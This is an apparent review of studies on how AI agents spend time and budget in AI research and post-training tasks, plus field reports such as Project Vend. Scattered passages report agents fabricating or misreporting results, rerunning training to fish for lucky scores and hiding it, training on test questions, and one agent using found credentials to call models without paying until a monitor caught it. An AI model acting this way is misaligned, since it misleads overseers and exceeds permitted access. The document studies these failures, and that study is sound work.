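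An agent running GPT-5 tried each task three times. It beat the older methods in only one of the 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the method from the original paper. On average, it produced valid results for 26.5% of the 39 sub-tasks. Its scores stopped improving after about nine hours. The recurring faults listed by Garikaparthi and colleagues included impatience, poor management of time and resources, and overconfidence in weak hypotheses. Agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. All three models are now old, so the success rate is a poor guide to current agents. However, some of the same faults appeared in a later study with newer models and much larger budgets.

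### Two questions from unpublished papers

That study, led by researchers at Princeton University, also used no automatic score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had not yet been published. Those papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would grade conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

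Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The Personas paper examines whether a chatbot's personality can be broken down into separate traits, each controlled by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy falls.

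Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. It had a Linux computer, web access, $3,000 of API credit for model calls and separate credit for renting GPUs. The deadline was 120 hours, which the researchers later extended by 24. The original authors helped set these amounts to be enough for one question from their paper. The agent could check its spending and remaining time at any point. It could also delegate work to subagents and send drafts to AI reviewers, one of which saw only the finished paper.

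Both papers were rejected. The Personas paper scored 2 out of 6, and David Africa of the AI Security Institute criticised its choice of traits, measures and data. The TabPFN paper scored 1. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the agent had tried only a few warning signals from inside the model and concluded from their failure that no such signal could work.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the crashes to a missing system directory and fixed the problem. The only technical obstacle the agents could not overcome was a bug in OpenClaw. In a survey before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught all five. The literature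 reviews impressed both graders, who also found the initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

### Where the time and money went

The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and comparing three methods. After about five hours it had some positive results from the first method and dropped the other two. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, often after tests too small to be conclusive. With more than 100 hours left, it stopped trying new approaches and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist.

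Because agents had settled too early in pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues added a rule that an agent could not start writing its paper in the first 48 hours unless a subordinate agent judged the exploration sufficient. Both agents still explored for less time than they had planned.

The order of the experiments also mattered. The Personas agent first extended its experiments to larger models and only later tested a rival method with the same training budget. That comparison overturned the paper's main claim. If the agent had run this comparison first, it would have had more time to change direction.

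By the original deadline, both agents had handed in drafts and lists of what they would do with more time. Their own AI reviewer had rated both drafts "Weak Reject". The TabPFN agent had stopped with three and a half hours left. The researchers then granted the extra day. The Personas agent spent nine hours of it testing a new method on three GPUs, and the method failed. The TabPFN agent submitted its final paper, which was also rated "Weak Reject", two hours before the new deadline. One of the two agents declared its project complete seven hours before a deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.

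Both agents spent less than half of their API credit for model calls. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* gives their spending as $1,130 and $1,235, which matches the shares that Kirgis and colleagues report. One agent also never used its prepaid $60 review from the strongest AI review tool available to it.

### The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether the results depended on one model and harness, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, with the same time and API credit. This agent made the opposite mistake and used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Spreading the credit evenly over six days would have meant spending about $21 an hour.

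| Question | Model | API credit used | Average per hour | Authors' grade |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Personas | Claude Opus 4.8 | $1,130 | about $8 | 2 out of 6 |
| TabPFN | Claude Opus 4.8 | $1,235 | about $9 | 1 out of 6 |
| TabPFN | GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,000 | about $60 | none |

GPT-5.6 Sol spent most of its credit trying out hypotheses before it began larger tests of one of them, and it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues judged that the experiments were again too small and that the paper contributed nothing new. The run improved on the earlier ones in one respect, by using a dataset with real changes instead of artificial ones.

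The harness explains part of the difference between the two models. Whenever GPT-5.6 Sol stopped with time and money left, the harness had another copy of the model review the paper and then restarted the agent. The run therefore cannot show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have stopped early by itself.

### Do agents misjudge how long their work takes?

Kirgis and colleagues think the Opus agents stopped early because they had learned from human writing how long work takes. A person with seven hours left before a deadline might have time for a few corrections. An agent can reread and edit the whole paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it does not seem to take this into account.

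The Personas agent's plan fits this explanation. A person might well need 42 hours to compare three methods, but the agent settled on one after five. That left 37 hours of its planned exploration, and agents checked their budgets frequently, according to the logs. A poor estimate doesn't explain why the agent didn't use those hours on the two methods it had dropped.

Agents also stop early on tasks where human working time hardly matters. In the Google search experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped once it had settled on an answer or run out of approaches. Both reasons also fit the research runs, where the Personas agent settled on a method and the TabPFN agent ran out of approaches.

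In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked without reasoning and handed in papers on the same two questions within a few days. In later runs with a high level of reasoning, it worked closer to the deadline. The model had learned from the same human writing in both cases, so something else must also affect when it stops, possibly the amount of reasoning or the changes the researchers made to the harness after the pilots.

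Researchers could test this explanation directly by telling some agents how long each stage of research usually takes an agent and leaving others to guess. If it is right, the informed agents should plan more work and stop later. Five runs, including the pilots, are too few for this comparison.

### Would spending more have helped?

Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or money would have changed the results much. They expect the papers would have been longer but had the same central flaws. On this view, the agents left credit unspent because of poor research judgement, and would have failed even if they had spent it all.

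The TabPFN review supports them. Nguyen asked for tests on more real datasets but wrote that these would not change the score unless the paper also introduced a new detection method. Africa's review of the Personas paper is less clear-cut. Africa named several missing experiments and wrote that running them could raise the score. The agent's own AI reviewer had pointed out some of the same weaknesses, including the hand-picked traits. The agents tended to respond to such criticism with caveats and narrower claims. Better use of the remaining credit might therefore have earned the Personas paper a higher grade, though not necessarily an acceptance.

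Unused credit was worth nothing to the agents once the project ended, so its opportunity cost was zero and any experiment that might improve the paper was worth its price in credit. An agent that stops with credit left either sees no such experiment or isn't looking for one, and a larger budget would fix neither problem.

The rerun shows that using up the credit is not enough, but it also complicates the argument. GPT-5.6 Sol explored for much longer than the Opus agents and then could not afford larger tests. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this partly explains why its experiments were weak. In that run, poor allocation was a cause of failure, and more credit might have helped.

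An agent can also use many tokens on the wrong part of a project. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analysed one run on the TabPFN question in detail. The run was apparently an earlier pilot, since the agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and received 57 messages from a human operator. The table shows where the run's 14.5 million tokens went.

| Activity | Tokens | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
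| Reviewing its own paper | 7.8 million | 54% |
| Writing the paper | 2.9 million | 20% |
| Engineering unrelated to the research | 2.2 million | 15% |
| Thinking of solutions | 22,000 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 1.6 million | 11% |

An AI model sorted the work into these categories and gave each step only one label, so some thinking about solutions may be counted under other categories. Even ten times the measured figure would be only 1.5% of the total. Pilditch and colleagues point out that the harness may have encouraged this pattern, for example by making it easy to revise a draft repeatedly. They suggest requiring agents to compare several methods before writing.

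Results from an automatically scored task also suggest that money alone achieves little. METR let agents spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model, and Opus 4.8 achieved a gain of about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

This evidence doesn't fully separate judgement from budgeting, because deciding when to abandon a hypothesis is part of both. A clearer test would have an expert choose the hypotheses and leave the spending to the agent. Poor papers and unspent credit would then show that budgeting is a separate problem.

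### Objections to the study

Two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the same faults appeared in all five of their runs, including the two pilots and the rerun. That is reasonable evidence that the faults are common, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often an agent would succeed. Before the runs, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate were right and the two results were independent, both papers would fall short of a weak acceptance 49% of the time.

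The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. In a comment marked as unsuitable for a formal review, Africa added that the agent's paper missed the point of the human one. In reply, Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms. Some faults were also obvious. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

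The AI reviews are weaker evidence than they seem. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but it was never given a good paper, so it might have rejected anything. One outside review tool recommended accepting early drafts. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with human submissions and have experts review them without knowing which were which.

The harness may also have held the agents back. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues saw no matching difference in the quality of the papers, and the rerun in Codex produced similar faults without OpenClaw, though they had spent less effort on adapting Codex. They also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw setup, with little success.

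An outside expert argued that a harness with tighter constraints would solve some of the problems, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story. The team replied that it was still improving the software and would keep testing. The Codex run partly supports the expert's argument, because a simple loop can keep an agent from stopping early. But the loop did not make the agent save money for its main experiments or find a better idea.

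The lead researchers also have known views on self-improvement, and two of them acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) that these views could have influenced the study. They recruited co-authors with different views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their first conclusions. The study's design may have contributed to the TabPFN agent's sweeping negative claim, because the agent had to produce a paper and could not report that it had failed.

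### Results with newer agents

The team plans to repeat the shadow evaluations with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but no results appear to have come out by early December 2026. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so the researchers were seeking special access to the model.

The closest follow-up is *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. It gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of that method's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models used some of their GPU time to repeat almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for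 better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training but still did not match its result, so a lack of ideas was not their only problem. Fable 5.1 started to implement the published method but gave up after several failed experiments, much as the Opus agents had abandoned their own hypotheses.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), a larger study, found more serious problems with honesty than the shadow evaluations did. Nine leading agents each wrote 15 papers on research directions that scientists at US national laboratories had not yet published. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. In the shadow evaluations, the researchers had specifically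 told the main agent to check its subordinates' results, which may explain some of the difference.

Newer agents still tend to stay close to existing work. *rTaste* (2026), a test of research judgement in models including Claude Opus 5.5, asked agents to propose experiments inspired by a recent paper. Reviewers judged that 66% of the experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, all four larger models began with the same check of the same argument in every version of the test.

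Agents have improved faster on shorter assignments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that their success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. Agents are still weak at planning experiments and judging research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

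## Improving a model on a fixed budget

The agents in the shadow evaluations had no score they could use to check whether their papers were improving. An agent whose job is to raise another model's test results can test that model after every change, as long as its budget covers the test. In 2026 several groups of researchers gave agents jobs of this kind, with a fixed amount of money or computer time. Most of the work is post-training, which means taking a base model that has only learned to predict text and training it further to follow instructions, solve problems or use tools.

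### Five services and $500

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, built an environment in which agents buy their experiments. The agent works on an ordinary computer without a GPU and can call five paid services:

- Training, which takes the agent's examples and settings and returns a fine-tuned version of the target model.
- Inference, which runs the target model before or after training.
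- Rollout, which provides answers from stronger models. The agent can use them as training examples or have those models judge its results.
- Evaluation, which runs a benchmark on the target model in a harness of the agent's choice and returns the score, the result of each task and the full logs.
- Sandbox, which rents out isolated computers for producing data or testing code.

A shared program checks the agent's balance before every call and deducts the cost afterwards. The agent sees what each call cost and can look up its balance at any time. Once it has spent its $500, it can't make any more paid calls, and any training in progress stops. The $500 doesn't cover the agent's own tokens or the final evaluation.

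In the main experiment, six agents tried to improve Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open base model that started in a very simple harness. They could change the training data, the training settings and the harness. Each agent worked on five benchmarks separately, with a budget of $500 per benchmark.

The RSI-Index is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves, averaged over the five benchmarks. If the target's score on a benchmark rises from *s*₀ to *s*, that share is (*s* − *s*₀)/(1 − *s*₀). On 100 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 raised the score from 17.67% to 50.33%, which is 40% of the possible improvement. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised the score from 31.67% to 97.78%, which is 97% of the possible improvement. Opus 5 had the highest RSI-Index, at 0.48.

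| Agent | RSI-Index | Software score | Mathematics score | Spent out of $2,500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Target before any changes | 0 | 17.7% | 31.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.48 | 50.3% | 97.8% | $1,910 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.45 | 52.7% | 95.6% | $2,084 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.43 | 53.3% | 87.8% | $1,096 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.41 | 35.7% | 88.3% | $1,343 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.33 | 18.7% | 88.9% | $862 |
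| GPT-6 Sol | 0.21 | 19.7% | 82.8% | $162 |

Scores rose in 29 of the 30 runs, but no agent achieved more than a quarter of the possible improvement on command-line tasks or on SkillsBench, a set of office, finance and science tasks. The agents could test their changes on the same tasks that decided the final score, so some of the gains may not carry over to new tasks. On the mathematics and science questions, the agents' harnesses had the target model answer each question several times and combined the answers, so part of those gains comes from more computation per question, which the index does not account for.

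### How the agents used their money

None of the agents spent its full $2,500. Meng and colleagues conclude that spending does not explain the ranking, because among the four best agents, higher spending did not always mean a higher index. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash achieved 90% of Opus 5's index while spending 57% as much. But across all six agents, the rankings by spending and by index nearly match. The two agents that spent the most came first and second, and the two that spent the least came last. Six agents are too few to show whether spending more would have helped the weaker ones or whether agents that are better at research find more experiments worth paying for.

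GPT-6 Sol is the clearest case of stopping too soon. It submitted its systems for the software and command-line benchmarks without completing any evaluation of them. The GPT agents ended every run themselves and spent 9 to 12 hours on research over their five runs, compared with 24 to 37 hours for the two Claude agents.

The researchers then gave Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra $1,000 instead of $500 on two benchmarks. Scores rose in three of the four cases. Astra's gains were only 7 more successes in 300 attempts and 5 more in 267, which could easily be chance. Opus 5 improved by more on the software problems but fell from 27% to 21% on the command-line tasks. It spent $869 instead of $440 there, close to 87% of its budget both times. The higher limit led the agent to spend more but not to use the money more effectively, although it is unclear how much of the drop was bad luck because there was only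 one run at each budget.

More training often made the target model worse. In eight of the ten pairs of versions the researchers compared, the version with more training scored lower. Several agents noticed this in their evaluations and switched to lighter training. Changes to the harness were safer. When Opus 5 worked with a related model that had already learned to follow instructions and could change only the harness, scores rose by 17 percentage points on software tasks and 12 on command-line tasks. When it could change only the training data for the base model, the software score rose by 2 points and the command-line score fell by 2.

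Training was still worth the money in some runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that an early version of its target model was writing malformed tool calls, so it trained a new version on 227 records of complete runs. The score on a small set of software problems rose from 34% to 60% with the same harness.

### Why this is not yet a loop

In these runs, a strong agent improves a weaker model and then stops. To create a self-improvement loop, the improved model would have to take over as the researcher and do the next round better than the original agent. Meng and colleagues did not test this. Their index measures skills such as mathematics and programming, and a model can improve at those without getting better at choosing experiments.

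The target could also learn from models that were already better than it. Buying examples from a stronger model is a good way to help a weaker one catch up, but the strongest model has no better model to learn from. Its developers would need another source of improvement, such as practice on problems with checkable answers or a new training method.

One small experiment came closer to a self-improvement loop, though even a real gain would have completed only one round. Qwen3.8-27B acted as the researcher and tried to improve a copy of itself on SkillsBench with a $500 budget. It trained one version on 472 examples and another on 856, then compared them on six tasks. The first version scored 0.75 against the original model's 0.58, so the agent submitted it. On all 37 tasks, however, the apparent gain disappeared: the submitted version scored 0.563 and the original 0.567. The agent had cancelled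 the full evaluation of the version trained on 856 examples.

### Working without ready-made services

PostTrainBench gives agents a similar job without the services. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, the agent has ten hours on one H100, a powerful GPU, to improve a small base model, and it gets no starter code. It must find or produce the training data, write the training program and decide how to use the time. The average score covers four base models and seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science and programming. The time limit applies even when the GPU is idle, so an agent that spends two hours debugging its training script loses a fifth of its budget. In RSIGym, the same two hours would use none of its budget.

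*PostTrainBench* reports that the best agent averaged 23.2% in March 2026, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had trained to follow instructions. Scores have since risen. LLM Stats' *PostTrainBench* page lists 37.1% for MiniMax M3, and AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench* page gave 36.6% for Kimi K3 in August. Each site lists a score for only one model, so neither shows how well the strongest current agents would do.

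Agents can beat a model's developers on a narrow goal. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained the small model Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of tool calls, while Google's own version scored 67%. The comparison favours the agent, which only had to raise that score, while Google needed a model that was useful for many purposes. Some agents stopped well before the ten-hour limit, and others broke the rules by training on the test questions or submitting a finished model they had downloaded.

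Managing a budget is harder when a customer sets several goals. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Oracle, had agents repeat a job that an engineer had already done for a real customer. The agents had to train a small model to turn questions in plain English into database queries. The model had to answer at least 60% of the questions in a public test correctly and write invalid queries for no more than 10% of the customer's own questions. It also had to respond within 15 seconds nine times out of ten on a computer without a GPU.

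Only two of the eight main runs met all three targets. Runs most often failed because their models wrote too many invalid queries for the customer's questions, and some of these models had done well on the public test. The engineer's model met every target and beat both successful runs on the public test, but the engineer took four months and trained more than 100 versions.

The agents had 12 hours of GPU time for training. In one case the planning agent scheduled ten hours of experiments, but the agent that carried out the plan used less than five. The remaining seven hours would have been enough to repeat all the work with a different base model. Some runs started from Ministral and others from Llama, but no agent in this study tested which was better, and every run used the same basic training method.

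Another agent misunderstood what its limit covered. In a run with GLM-5.3-Flash, the program that managed the GPU applied the 12-hour limit, which was meant only for training, to the final tests as well. After saving its trained model, the agent then skipped one of the accuracy tests, even though it had enough GPU time to run it.

### When the job needs a new method

The agents in RSIGym and PostTrainBench can do well by applying known methods carefully. Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test whether agents can invent new ones. It uses SDPO, a method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), as the point of comparison. When a model fails a programming problem, many training methods use only the fact that it failed. SDPO also uses the error message. The model processes its failed attempt again with the error message in its context, which changes the probabilities it gives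 to each token. Training then moves the model towards those new probabilities, so it learns which parts of its answer to change.

Working offline, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of SDPO's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved none, as described earlier. The 15% figure compares the methods after similar amounts of time and counts only the legitimate part of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain. Even that part seems to have come from older methods the agent had access to. On a generous reading, Owen and Bye put GPT-5.6 Sol's figure at 35%.

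The agents' repeated training runs wasted GPU time and made their results less reliable. Suppose a method doesn't improve the model, but its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will be about 3 points above the method's true average. If an agent reports only that run, it has used ten runs' worth of GPU time, and the gain it reports is due to chance. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report.

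In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and it still did not match the paper's score. Of the newer models that probably knew the paper, GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the method, though it did not mention where the idea came from. Carrying out a known method, or testing it properly, was evidently hard for these agents too. But the evidence comes from one paper, and another method might be easier to reproduce.

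The starting point affects the result in METR's task of speeding up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes, in 82 steps. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that each further 1% gain now takes people about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500. At that rate, Claude Opus 4.8's gain of about 1.5% would have cost about $3,750 in human work.

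METR uses such figures to estimate an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets, the agent achieves more. The estimates for six models ranged from zero to $3,300, so people would have been the better investment for most of a $10,000 budget. METR considers the estimate of human costs very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since.

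### Who provides the score

Unlike the shadow evaluations, these experiments all have automatic scores. They differ in how much infrastructure the agent receives and whether it has to come up with a new idea.

| Experiment | What the agent receives | Needs a new idea? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSIGym | Five paid services | No | 48% of the possible improvement |
| PostTrainBench | One GPU, no starter code | No | About 37%, compared with 51% for the developers' versions |
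| Database queries at Oracle | GPU time and training data | No | Two of eight main runs met every target |
| InnovationEval | 3,000 GPU-hours and starting code | Yes | 15% of the gain from SDPO |
| METR's training task | Highly tuned code and up to $10,000 | Usually | About 1.5% faster training |

Agents did best when they had ready-made services and did not need a new idea. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and measures, and some left more room for easy improvement than others. RSIGym started from an untuned base model in a minimal harness, so standard methods could raise the model's score substantially. InnovationEval and METR's task started from work that people had already optimised.

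In all five cases, people supplied the automatic score. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents could build their own. Each of nine agents had to produce a test of at least 100 questions that would rank 13 models in the same order as 14 established benchmarks. Each had three hours, $100 for its own tokens and $100 for trying out questions on other models.

The best tests put about 75% of pairs of models in the right order. Guessing would get 50%, and the established benchmarks disagree with one another enough that no test could get more than about 91%. An agent that relied on such a test to choose between two versions of a model could pick the worse one a quarter of the time. It would probably do worse, since two versions of one model tend to be more alike than two models from different companies. A simple sample of 120 public questions, with quotas set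 by people, ordered the models better than four of the eight agent-built tests that ran to completion.

The ninth test, by Claude Fable 5, reached its $120 spending limit before it had measured all the models, leaving 19 of its 39 scores missing. A higher price does not make a test more accurate, since the cheapest test to run ordered the most pairs correctly. In a research project, the agent pays to run the test again for every version it tries. At $25 per evaluation, ten evaluations would use half of a $500 budget.

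### What the services leave to the agent

In RSIGym, agents send requests to ready-made services that launch training runs and run finished models, two jobs that agents do badly. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involve launching them and 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models. The mistake with the 12-hour limit at Oracle would also be less likely in RSIGym, because a central program determines what counts towards the budget.

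RSIGym's design removes some budgeting decisions. The agent's own tokens are free, so it never has to choose between thinking longer and running another experiment. Each benchmark also has its own $500, so an agent that has nearly solved the mathematics problems cannot move the remaining money to the command-line tasks. The experiments on dividing one budget among several tasks suggest that agents would often divide the money badly if they could move it.

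The agent still has to decide how much to spend on data, training and evaluation, and when to stop. The services did little to improve these decisions. GPT-6 Sol could always see its balance but stopped after spending 6% of its money, and Opus 5 spent twice as much on the command-line tasks but scored lower. Meng and colleagues did not run the same agents on a bare machine with the same budget, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from the services.

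A service can also enforce a limit only on spending that passes through it. In one RSIGym run, Opus 5 found the login details for its own model on the computer it was using. It sent test requests to about 14 models and checked its balance before and after each one. The balance did not change, which confirmed that it had found a way to use models without paying. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests worth about six cents and excluded it from their results.

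## Reports and logs from agents in use

Researchers who give an agent a fixed budget can record every dollar and token it uses, but most agents at work aren't monitored that closely. Evidence of how they use resources comes mainly from forum complaints, bug reports and a few companies that have let agents handle real money.

### What users complain about

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about coding tools, AI agents and models that people run on their own computers. They looked for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They left out general complaints, service outages and tasks that were beyond the agent's abilities.

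The researchers first read posts to list types of failure, then had GPT-5.1 search for types they had missed. The final list had 23 types. GPT-5.1 then labelled every passage in the collection that described a failure, and found 6,623 in 4,367 posts. Three of the 23 types concern resource use.

| Type of failure | Passages | Share of the 6,623 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Running on without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
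| Using far more than the task needed | 603 | 9.1% |
| Stopping before the task was done | 301 | 4.5% |

These percentages are shares of the passages about failures, not of posts, users or tasks. Endless or idle running was the most common of the 23 types, but its 1,017 passages equal 0.6% of the number of posts collected. In one case, an agent stuck in a loop apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. In a typical complaint about wasteful methods, an agent sent 50 items to a model one by one when a simple lookup would have worked.

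Two of the researchers checked the labels on 95 posts. On average across the types, 95% of GPT-5.1's labels were right, but it found only 66% of the failures the researchers had marked. If it misses some types more often than others, the shares in the table are inaccurate.

The combined share of the three resource types rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month over the 18 months. Over the same period, failures to follow instructions or an agreed plan fell from 31% to 21% of the total. Mittal and colleagues suggest that people now give agents longer tasks, which leave more room for waste. The fall in instruction and plan failures may also explain part of the rise, because the shares must add up to 100%. When one type's share falls, the others' shares rise even if the number of complaints about them stays the same.

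Forum posts are a poor guide to how often failures happen, since people write about what annoys or surprises them. Almost half of the posts describing failures came from one community, r/ClaudeAI. Mittal and colleagues therefore also showed written examples of the failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five types. Of the 17 people who rated endless or idle running, 11 had experienced it. With so few people, the true share among such users could be from about 40% to 80%. The ranking of the 23 types on Reddit barely correlated (0.03) with their ranking in the survey.

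### Bug reports and a borrowed scheduler

When an agent hangs, the model may not be at fault. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) reviewed more than 40,000 GitHub issues, which are public reports that users file about software. The issues covered six harnesses and toolkits for building agents: OpenClaw, AutoGen, CrewAI, LangGraph, Codex and Claude Code. The paper sorted the recurring problems into two groups, scheduling and lost context.

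The scheduling problems arise because a harness can run only a fixed number of jobs at once, in slots that She calls lanes. In one report, background jobs filled every lane, and a user's message waited more than six hours. In another, subordinate agents that had finished their work kept their lanes for over 11 minutes, and new requests queued behind them. In a third, a routine background check got stuck in a loop and sent so many requests that it triggered the model provider's rate limit, which affected every agent on the system.

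The other group includes an agent that lost all memory of its earlier conversations and current tasks when its context window overflowed. The agent then filed a bug report about the problem. In another case, logs from software tests filled 6.3 gigabytes of memory and crashed the harness, which lost the state of every active session.

She does not count the issues in each group, and all the examples come from OpenClaw. The examples show that such faults occur, but not how common they are or whether the other five programs have them. Issue trackers also mix faults of the model with faults of the harness. A model that repeats a failing command all night and a harness that keeps restarting a finished job produce the same bill, and the person who files the report often can't tell which fault caused it.

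AgentRM (She) is a program that sits between the harness and the model and schedules agents' work with methods that operating systems use to share a processor among programs. It keeps separate queues for users' messages, the work of subordinate agents and background jobs, and serves them in that order. A job that runs for a long time drops to a lower queue, but the scheduler periodically raises the priority of waiting jobs so that none waits forever. Every five seconds, AgentRM checks for turns that have hung for more than 30 seconds. It retries them and, if the retry fails, frees the lane for other work. It holds back new requests when usage nears the provider's rate limit.

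She compared this scheduler with simpler ones in five simulations. The delays in the table are 95th percentiles, so 95% of turns had a shorter delay.

| Simulated test | Turns that hang | Delay, first come first served | Delay, AgentRM | Turns per minute, first come first served | Turns per minute, AgentRM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal use | 5% | 70 s | 4.5 s | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Sudden burst | 8% | 50 s | 47 s | 31.8 | 31.9 |
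| High load | 10% | 640 s | 323 s | 14.6 | 24.5 |
| Waves of rate limits | 5–40% | 90 s | 43 s | 13.0 | 14.4 |
| Frequent faults | 30% | 563 s | 78 s | 4.1 | 11.0 |

The 86% cut in delay and 168% rise in throughput given in the paper's summary come only from the test with frequent faults. Under high load, delay fell by 50% and throughput rose by 68%, but 269 of the 280 turns still lagged by more than 30 seconds, compared with 277 under the simple scheduler.

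The simulation also assumes that half of the hung turns succeed when AgentRM retries them. Real recovery rates may be lower, and some retries would duplicate a payment. A real harness would have to distinguish a hung turn from a slow one, such as a long training job. Still, AgentRM completed more work with the same number of lanes without changing the model.

To reduce the loss of context, She tested a method that summarises old messages instead of deleting them. In a simulated 200-turn session, it kept 99% of the key information, compared with 65% for an earlier summarising method. But it used about twice as many tokens on summaries (34,330 compared with 17,212).

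### A shop in an office

An agent's decisions are easier to see when it runs a business, because each purchase and sale changes the cash balance. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that an agent nicknamed Claudius ran for about a month in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, set up the shop with Anthropic and restocked it for an hourly fee. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments.

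Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, started with a sum of money and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge. It could search the web, write to suppliers, keep notes on its cash flow and talk to customers in the office chat.

The shop lost money. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It bought a large batch and sold it at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Claudius also gave employees a 25% discount, although they made up almost all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

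Some of Claudius's losses came from missed chances to make money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell online for $15, it merely promised to keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95.

By December, the shop had branches in New York and London and few weeks ended in a loss, according to *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on the second phase. In this phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Its stock list always showed what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before placing an order. It also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, a requirement Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Customers paid more and waited longer as a result, but the quotes were realistic.

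Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. It set sales targets, and the first agent needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses. They sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", which used up tokens without producing any sales.

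Project Vend cannot show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic replaced the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period. The customers' behavior also changed, as employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. These customers were unusual, since many were trying to trick the agent. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, with more than $14,000 in sales. Even this wider trial involved small sums and customers who knew a lot about AI.

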